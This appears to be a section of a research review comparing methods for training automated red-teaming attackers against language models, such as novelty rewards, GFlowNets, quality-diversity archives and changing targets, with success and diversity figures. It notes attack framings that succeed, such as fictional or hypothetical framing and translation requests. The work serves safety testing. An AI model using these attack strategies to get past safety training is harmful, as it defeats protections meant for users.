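| Training | Attack success rate | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| With a bonus for randomness | 73.4% | 0.34 |
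| With rebalanced updates | 83.8% | 0.30 |

With the bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels, but its attacks still wrapped the request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. The figures don't include the attacker before training, so they can't show how much variety it lost. Since the target was fixed, they also can't show whether joint training reduces or worsens the collapse.

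The reward may have encouraged the collapse. A judge scored both the target's reply and how well each prompt followed an attack strategy described in the attacker's instructions. An attacker that earns points for following one strategy has less incentive to try others. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but did not try it.

### Tava's replication

Tava repeated the joint training with a simpler reward that depended only on whether an attack succeeded. The attacker was Qwen2.5 14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. Twice in each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from the results. The target then trained on some of the successful attacks. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds, so the attacker was updated 24 times and the target 12 times.

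At the final check, the attackers' diversity retention (ADR) was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, meaning they had lost 37% to 39% of their original spread. Among attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original target had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%.

In two of the runs, variety first increased, reaching an ADR of 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two. It declined later, as hypothetical and fictional framing rose from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The same family of attack dominated Bullwinkel and colleagues' samples.

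The three runs ended with different mixes of strategies. Fictional framing made up 79% of successes at the end of one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third, where four strategies each made up at least 17%. Several separate runs may therefore cover more strategies than a single run, even if each attacker comes to rely on only a few.

Because the target kept changing in all three runs, the study couldn't show whether the changes slowed the narrowing, caused it or made no difference.

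### A changing target against a frozen one

In the follow-up, Tava compared three attackers: one trained against a changing target, one against a frozen target, and one against a changing target with half the usual learning rate. The table gives ADR and the share of attacks that succeeded against the original target.

| | Changing target | Frozen target | Changing target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
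| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Success after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

Halfway through, the attacker with the changing target was much more varied, but it was also less successful. Attackers usually lose variety as they improve, so part of the gap might only mean that this attacker had made less progress. Tava therefore grouped the checkpoints by success rate and compared the average ADR within each group:

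| Share of attacks that succeed | Changing target | Frozen target | Changing target, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50–60% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 70% or more | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

The changing target kept its advantage at intermediate success rates, so slower progress doesn't explain the advantage. At high success rates, the advantage almost disappeared. The averages in the first two rows are imprecise because each comes from only one to four checkpoints.

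A delay can still help a developer who stops early. After eight updates, the attacker trained against the changing target had an ADR of 1.105, slightly above its starting level, and could already break 92% of the test requests within eight attempts.

By the end, both attackers relied on a single pattern. In the last four updates, the most common four-word opening began 83% to 88% of the attacks on the changing target and 80% to 92% of those on the frozen one. Their favoured strategies differed somewhat. Against the changing target, 57% to 62% of attacks used hypothetical framing, while the attacker with the frozen target alternated between hypothetical framing and requests for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list.

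These differences may have nothing to do with the target. Tava ran only one seed for each attacker, and in the first study, runs with identical settings also ended with different mixes. The attackers' ADR already differed before the target's first update, at 0.915 and 1.074. The attacker with the frozen target also made two extremely large updates at the start, which could have pushed it towards a narrow set of attacks by chance.

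After 12 updates, the three attackers from the first study, which also faced a changing target, had ADR values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70. With the new run's 0.89, the average is 0.76, so the new run was unusually high. The frozen target's 0.50 is still well below all four values, which supports a real delay, but the typical gap between changing and frozen targets is probably nearer 0.27 than 0.40.

### Whether retraining removed the old attacks

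Active Attacks depends on the target refusing the attacks that earlier attackers found. If those attacks still work after retraining, the attacker has no incentive to find different ones. Tava's records can be used to check whether they still worked.

For each new attack, Tava found the most similar attack on the same request from the previous update. If that earlier attack had succeeded, the new one was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed. With the changing target, this advantage was 14.1 points right after the target's updates and 12.7 points at other times. Effective retraining should make the advantage smaller right after an update, because the target has just learned to refuse the earlier successes. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 5.3 points, so any reduction was small.

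The target was trained very lightly, with each update using at most 64 successful attacks and 32 harmless examples in about 12 optimization steps. It learned to prefer refusals on the examples it had just trained on, but over the last four updates the attacker still succeeded on 57% to 65% of its attempts against the current target.

Yun and colleagues retrained their targets for 200 steps, with 1,024 examples per step. In their final tests, targets trained this way on prompts from the fixed-target attacker blocked an average of 98% of that attacker's prompts. The figure for Active Attacks was 99.6%. Their attackers therefore had to find different attacks, while Tava's could keep making small changes to what already worked.

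### Why the studies may disagree

How thoroughly the target learns is one of several differences between the studies. Researchers have tested few of them directly.

| Difference | Active Attacks | Tava's experiments | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retraining | 200 large steps per round | about 12 small steps per round | Indirect: old attacks kept working in Tava's experiment |
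| Attacker resets | every 1,000 steps | never | None |
| Prompts included | pooled from all rounds | current attacker only | Indirect: strategy shares over whole runs |
| Attacker's objective | prompts in proportion to reward | success only | Partial: Active Attacks also helped other objectives |
| Measure of variety | mainly harm categories and cross-attacks | distance between attacks on one request | None: no study applies both to the same attackers |

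Pooling successes from across a run can make a search look more varied even if each attacker is narrow. In Tava's first run, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes at the last update but 65% over the whole run. In the second run the figures were 63% and 44%, and in the third they were almost equal. Saving successful prompts throughout training would have given a more balanced collection in two of the three runs, with no change to the attacker or the target. ADR excludes these earlier prompts.

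The attacker's objective probably matters too. In all 72 updates of Tava's first three runs, the successful attacks on a request were more similar to each other than the valid attacks on it were overall. Rewarding only success therefore favours a narrower set of attacks from the start. But Tava never changed the reward, so this is only an association, and a shared cause could explain both the success and the similarity.

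Yun and colleagues partly tested this by adding Active Attacks to two reinforcement learning methods, one that only maximizes reward and one with a novelty bonus. Both methods did better in cross-attacks with Active Attacks than without it. So the approach can help without a GFlowNet, although these experiments again combined retraining, resets and pooling.

The studies also gave their attackers different tasks. In Active Attacks, the attacker chooses what to ask for, so when the target starts refusing questions about private addresses, the attacker can switch to another subject. Bullwinkel et al. and Tava supplied the harmful request, so the attacker could vary only how it asked. Changing the subject may be much easier than finding a new way to get a refused request answered.

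Both findings could therefore be true of the same attacker. Retraining the target could lead the attacker to find new categories of harm while using the same framing in each. This would help a developer learn which harms a model can cause, but it would reveal little about which strategies get past the model's defences.

### Self-play with one model or many

Other self-play results favour a changing target more than Tava's do. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which trains a single model to play both attacker and target. Its attacks stayed more varied in wording and meaning than those of an attacker trained alone, whose diversity declined. On a two-dimensional map, the attacks from the attacker trained alone formed tight clusters, while the self-play attacks were spread much more widely.

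The same study reports that self-play produced new strategies. Its evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, which was 24.7 for the self-play attacks and 8.6 for the others under the original model. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a familiar strategy in awkward wording can also have a high perplexity.

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker and target share one set of weights, so training the target to refuse also changes the attacker. That change might itself keep the attacker from settling on one pattern, so comparing Self-RedTeam with an attacker trained alone doesn't isolate the effect of facing a target that becomes harder to attack.

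More varied attacks don't guarantee a safer target either. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO, starting both from the same 7-billion-parameter model and using an attacker of that size. The target trained with Self-RedTeam failed on 41.1% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, while the one trained with AdvGRPO failed on 31.7%, even though AdvGRPO's attacks were narrower. The methods also differ in their rewards and training algorithms, so the result doesn't show that variety is useless, only that other parts of the training can matter more.

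GPT-Red, OpenAI's internal attacker, trains against several different targets at once, all of which keep learning. Wallace and colleagues first tried self-play with a single target and report that diversity improved when they used several. A strategy that works on only one target earns less reward. This benefit comes from facing different targets at the same time, which doesn't require an easy-to-hard order. Some of the variety in Active Attacks could also come from differences between targets, since its five attackers face five different versions of the target. Training attackers on all five versions at once, with the same total budget, would show whether the order adds anything.

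## Methods that reward diversity directly, without a schedule

A developer who wants more varied attacks can reward variety directly and leave the target model unchanged. These methods are the baseline that an easy-to-hard schedule has to beat. If they produce equally varied attacks, varied attacks from a schedule are not evidence that the order of its stages matters.

### Novelty rewards

Hong and colleagues add two kinds of term to the usual objective for a trained attacker. An entropy bonus rewards randomness, and novelty rewards favour prompts unlike those the attacker has already written:

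$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big]$$

The weights $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts. One novelty reward is minus the prompt's Self-BLEU score against all earlier prompts. The other is minus its total similarity to them in embedding space:

$$B_{\cos}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$$

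The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains every prompt from the run so far, and $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$. Each repeated attack adds a near-copy to $\mathcal{X}$, which lowers the reward for the next repetition. Retraining the target model also lowers the reward for old attacks. Unlike a novelty reward, which penalizes only similar text, retraining can block differently worded attacks on the same weakness.

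In one experiment, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review to make GPT-2 continue it offensively. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding distance and did not change Self-BLEU. Adding the Self-BLEU reward improved both measures. Using all the terms together produced the most varied prompts, with a similar success rate. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helped much less.

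Hong and colleagues also found 196 prompts that drew replies from the Llama 2 chat model that a classifier labeled toxic. The classifier was probably wrong about some of them. In one published example, the prompt is a muddled question about being a doctor, and the model politely replies that a language model can't become one. The classifier gave this reply a 94% probability of being toxic.

In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested novelty rewards on the same model with a different classifier and found no successful prompts. The prompts varied widely, with an average embedding distance of 0.85. Because the objective adds its terms together, an attacker that never succeeds can still improve its score by varying its prompts. A novelty reward therefore doesn't solve the cold-start problem, where a schedule has the clearest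 advantage.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues used a GFlowNet, the kind of objective that Active Attacks later combined with a changing target. They kept the target fixed and defined the reward for a prompt as

$$R(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log p(\text{toxic} \mid x, y)\big]\Big)\; p_{ref}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

The first factor is large when the classifier is confident that the replies are toxic. The second is large when the prompt is likely under an ordinary language model, which favours natural text. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how sharply each factor counts. Training then minimizes

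$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\pi(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $Z$ is a number that the program learns along with the attacker. The loss is zero for every prompt only if $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$, so that the attacker writes each prompt in proportion to its reward. If there were only two possible prompts, with rewards of 3 and 1, $Z$ would be 4 and the attacker would write them 75% and 25% of the time.

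This objective alone worked poorly on models with safety training, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They saved every prompt from the first stage that was toxic and natural enough, then trained the initial model to imitate the saved prompts, all with equal weight. The second stage took less than 5% of the total training time. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, averaged over five runs.

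| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98.5% | 90.8% on one, 0% on the other nine |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 4.5–43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then imitation | 85.2% | 22.9–77.2% |

By the end of training, the reward-only attacker was generating almost identical prompts, which explains why those prompts failed on nearly every other model. The imitation stage had a large effect, which shows that a training run can find many good prompts that the attacker rarely generates by the end.

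Lee and colleagues also retrained a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each method's prompts. The copy trained on the full two-stage method's prompts best resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers, while the two-stage attacker's prompts still worked on all the other copies. This resembles the one-sided cross-attack result for Active Attacks, but the two-stage method uses no schedule. Active Attacks was compared against a two-stage method of this kind, so its 28% cross-attack success rate reflects failures beyond those such a method already finds.

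That baseline may not have been the best possible. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and that the unreliable rewards in red-teaming make the collapse worse. Its method compares prompts in pairs, so it doesn't need to learn $Z$. If each prompt's probability is proportional to its reward, the ratio between two prompts' probabilities equals the ratio between their rewards, whatever $Z$ is. A more stable attacker of this kind might find some of the failures that Active Attacks found by retraining the target.

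### Archives that keep one prompt of each kind

*Rainbow Teaming* uses a quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, set up a grid with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, and stored one prompt in each of the 100 cells. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt at random from the archive and choose a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
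2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt, first for the new cell's risk category and then for its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Otherwise, send it to the target model. A judge compares the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, and the prompt with the more harmful reply keeps the cell.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old models.

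A prompt from one cell can be the starting point for a prompt in another, much as POET moved walking controllers between obstacle courses. No one has to decide which cells are easy or in what order to fill them. An easy-to-hard order may still emerge, because the easy cells are likely to fill first and then provide starting points for the hard ones.

To test this transfer, Samvelyan and colleagues ran one version that wrote every new prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates on Llama 2 than the full method. The second version is the better test of transfer between cells, because it still improves on earlier prompts.

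They give exact figures for a different task, finding trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answers wrongly. With reuse, the search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when it wrote every question from scratch. The average quality score was 0.91 instead of 0.79, and Self-BLEU was 0.50 instead of 0.60, which means the questions were more varied. The search without reuse mostly missed cells for short questions. These tests show that stepping stones help, but not whether they have to lead from easy cells to hard ones.

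In another experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives for Llama 2 7B and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of them. The success rate of the prompts in the other three fell from 92% to 0.3%, so under the repair rule the separate runs had found almost entirely the same failures. When they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. Retraining the model may have pushed the search towards new failures, but the 39% and 0.3% aren't directly comparable, because the new search could adapt its prompts to the retrained model and the three older archives were built before the retraining.

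The grid also limits what the search can discover, because an attack style missing from the list has no cell. The program does not check whether a prompt uses the style its cell stands for.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained attacker models to fill such a grid. Their method, QDRT, tells the attacker which risk category $c$ and attack style $s$ to use, and rewards the prompt by

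$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\big]$$

The three factors are the probability that the reply belongs to the category, the probability that the prompt uses the style, and the reply's toxicity score. Several attackers specialize in different styles. The store of past prompts has a separate section for each cell, so a common kind of attack can't push out a rare one.

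The table shows the share of cells that each method filled. The three trained methods had equal numbers of evaluations and training steps.

| Target model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward only | GFlowNet | QDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 81% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82% | 66% | 79% | 97% |

The first column shows results for an attacker that had only been trained on examples to write a prompt for a named cell. It already covered about as much of the grid as the GFlowNet, which wasn't told which cell to target. Telling an attacker what kind of prompt to write can therefore produce much of the variety.

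A cell counts as filled even if its prompt is weak, so Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the toxicity scores in the grid. Dividing this sum by the coverage shows that QDRT's average score per filled cell was within 10% of the GFlowNet's on all three models, so QDRT filled more cells with prompts of similar strength. The comparison favours QDRT, though, because the same grid defines its reward and measures coverage.

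Active Attacks' clearest gain was in the range of harm categories it covered, but QDRT covers nearly every category on a fixed target by rewarding each one directly. Running both methods on the same models would show whether retraining the target adds anything once each category is rewarded.

### Choosing the goals first

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, separate the choice of what to attack from the attack itself. A language model first writes many different goals, each with a yes-or-no test for whether a reply meets it. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal, with the reward

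$$R = R_{success} \times R_{example} \times R_{diversity} \times R_{length}$$

On the first attempt, $R_{example}$ favours prompts close to a sample attack for that goal. On later attempts, the diversity factor takes its place:

$$R_{diversity} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{style}(p_t), \phi_{style}(p_T)\big)$$

This compares the new prompt $p_T$ with the most similar earlier attempt $p_t$. The program first removes the directions in embedding space that the goals occupy, so the comparison mainly measures differences in style. The length factor penalizes long prompts, since an attacker could otherwise look varied by adding irrelevant text. Because the factors are multiplied, a novel prompt that fails earns very little, whereas it could earn more under the sum that Hong and colleagues used.

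The next table gives results for eliciting unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. Each trained attacker's figures are averages over three training runs and ten attempts per goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, one attempt in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
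| Varied goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The varied goals contributed less than the table suggests. A general content filter judged these successes. The attacker trained on single attempts passed the tests for its assigned goals only 15% of the time, and those trained on several attempts passed only 3% of the time. The training reward averaged the scores from the filter and the goal's own test, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the filter.

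In a second task, prompt injection, the goal's own test was the only measure of success. Single-attempt training raised the success rate from 2% to 32%, while diversity fell only from 0.23 to 0.21. Varied goals work much better when the attacker can't earn a reward by ignoring them.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, builds on a similar idea. Each instruction to the attacker combines a general goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals used in training and from 21% to 29% on new ones. However, the untrained model's successful attacks were on average slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models.

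Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for prompts that differ from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. In one setup, this improved success on new goals and made the successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without this reward, training collapsed and the success rate on the training goals became extremely low. The two rewards had equal weight, and a different balance might prevent the collapse. An attacker can also keep earning the added reward by repeating a single pattern that is far from the fixed set.

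### Does variety reduce success?

Researchers often describe a trade-off between success and variety, and several experiments show it. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter from Rainbow Teaming, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became more alike (Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79) because the search reused effective prompts in many cells.

Success rate and variety don't have to conflict. An attacker that drew at random from all the prompts that work would always succeed, and its attacks would be as varied as the model's weaknesses. Real attackers are far from this ideal, so a better search can improve both. QDRT improved both over a GFlowNet, and Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards did the same on chat models.

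Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes another example, Capital One's Adaptive Instruction Composition. The method combines harmful requests with jailbreak tactics from public collections, in more than eight trillion possible ways. A small model learns from each result which combinations to try next. Over 10,000 trials on each of three open models, the method succeeded more than twice as often as combining them at random and found a wider range of requests that worked.

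That range may be wider only because more attacks succeeded. The successful attacks also fell into categories already in the public collections. Help Net Security interprets this as finding known kinds of weakness more efficiently, which fits the "faster" hypothesis.

How much variety reduces success also depends on how many attempts the developer can make. In Beutel and colleagues' experiment, the attacker rewarded only for success did better than the varied ones on a single attempt. But when only the best of ten attempts at each goal counted, that attacker and the ones trained on several attempts succeeded on every goal. A developer who can save the successes and discard the rest loses little by using a varied attacker, unless the target model is so robust that successes are rare.

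The relationship between an attacker's success and its variety can even reverse depending on which prompts the measure includes. Beutel and colleagues measured the variety of all attempts, so their untrained attacker scored highest even though 99% of its prompts failed. Padmakumar and colleagues measured only successful attacks, and among their trained models, the more successful ones were also more varied.

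In *Jailbreak-Zero*, researchers at Meta measure coverage of safety policies, which define whole classes of unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues give the attacker 10,000 attempts for each combination of policy and language, then calculate

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{p,l} > 1000\right]$$

where $x_{p,l}$ is the number of distinct successful prompts for policy $p$ in language $l$. With 14 policies and eight languages, there are 112 combinations. Hu and colleagues also measure how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. They argue that on a fixed budget, coverage, variety and realism conflict more as models become safer, because an attacker can reach the threshold most easily by relying on a few strong strategies or on unnatural wording.

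The threshold makes this measure unsuitable for detecting rare failures. If the attacker finds 900 working prompts for a policy, the policy still counts as uncovered, just as it would if the attacker found none. If a schedule mainly helped by reaching a few failures that direct search misses, coverage would not change.

### Combining a schedule with a diversity reward

The best way to separate the two effects is to run a diversity reward with and without a schedule on the same budget. Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, test part of this. Their attacker first trains only for novelty, without any reward for harmful replies. A second stage rewards both novelty and toxicity, and makes the toxicity reward harder to earn over time:

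$$R_{tox}(x) = \sigma\big(a\,[T(x) - \tau_t]\big), \qquad \tau_t = \tau_{start} + (\tau_{end} - \tau_{start})\,\frac{t}{t_{max}}$$

$T(x)$ is the highest toxicity score among several replies to the prompt, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The constant $a$ sets how sharply the reward rises around the threshold $\tau_t$. For example, with $a = 10$, a top score of 0.4 gives a reward of 0.73 when the threshold is 0.3, but only 0.05 when it is 0.7. Mild failures therefore guide the attacker early in training but have little effect later. The penalty for drifting from the first-stage attacker also gradually weakens during training.

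On a small Llama 3.2 model, ToxiPrompt had a Self-BLEU of 0.03 and an average toxicity of 0.65, compared with 0.43 and 0.57 for the GFlowNet and 0.47 and 0.16 for Hong and colleagues' method. People who read a sample of each method's most harmful results also rated ToxiPrompt's as the most harmful. But ToxiPrompt takes longer to train than single-stage methods and uses a separate model to paraphrase its prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the schedule's effect. Self-BLEU also measures only differences in wording.

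One of Lee and Lee's ablations comes closer. With the same number of queries, they kept the drift penalty constant instead of weakening it, and the attacks became less varied and less toxic. This suggests a gradual change can help even when the attacker already has a novelty reward. However, the experiment varies how far the attacker may move from its starting point, not how hard the problem is. None of their ablations holds the toxicity threshold constant, which would test the easy-to-hard part directly.

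Active Attacks also improved the cross-attack results of an attacker that already had a novelty bonus, so the bonus doesn't account for the whole benefit. However, that test didn't isolate the effect of the changing target.
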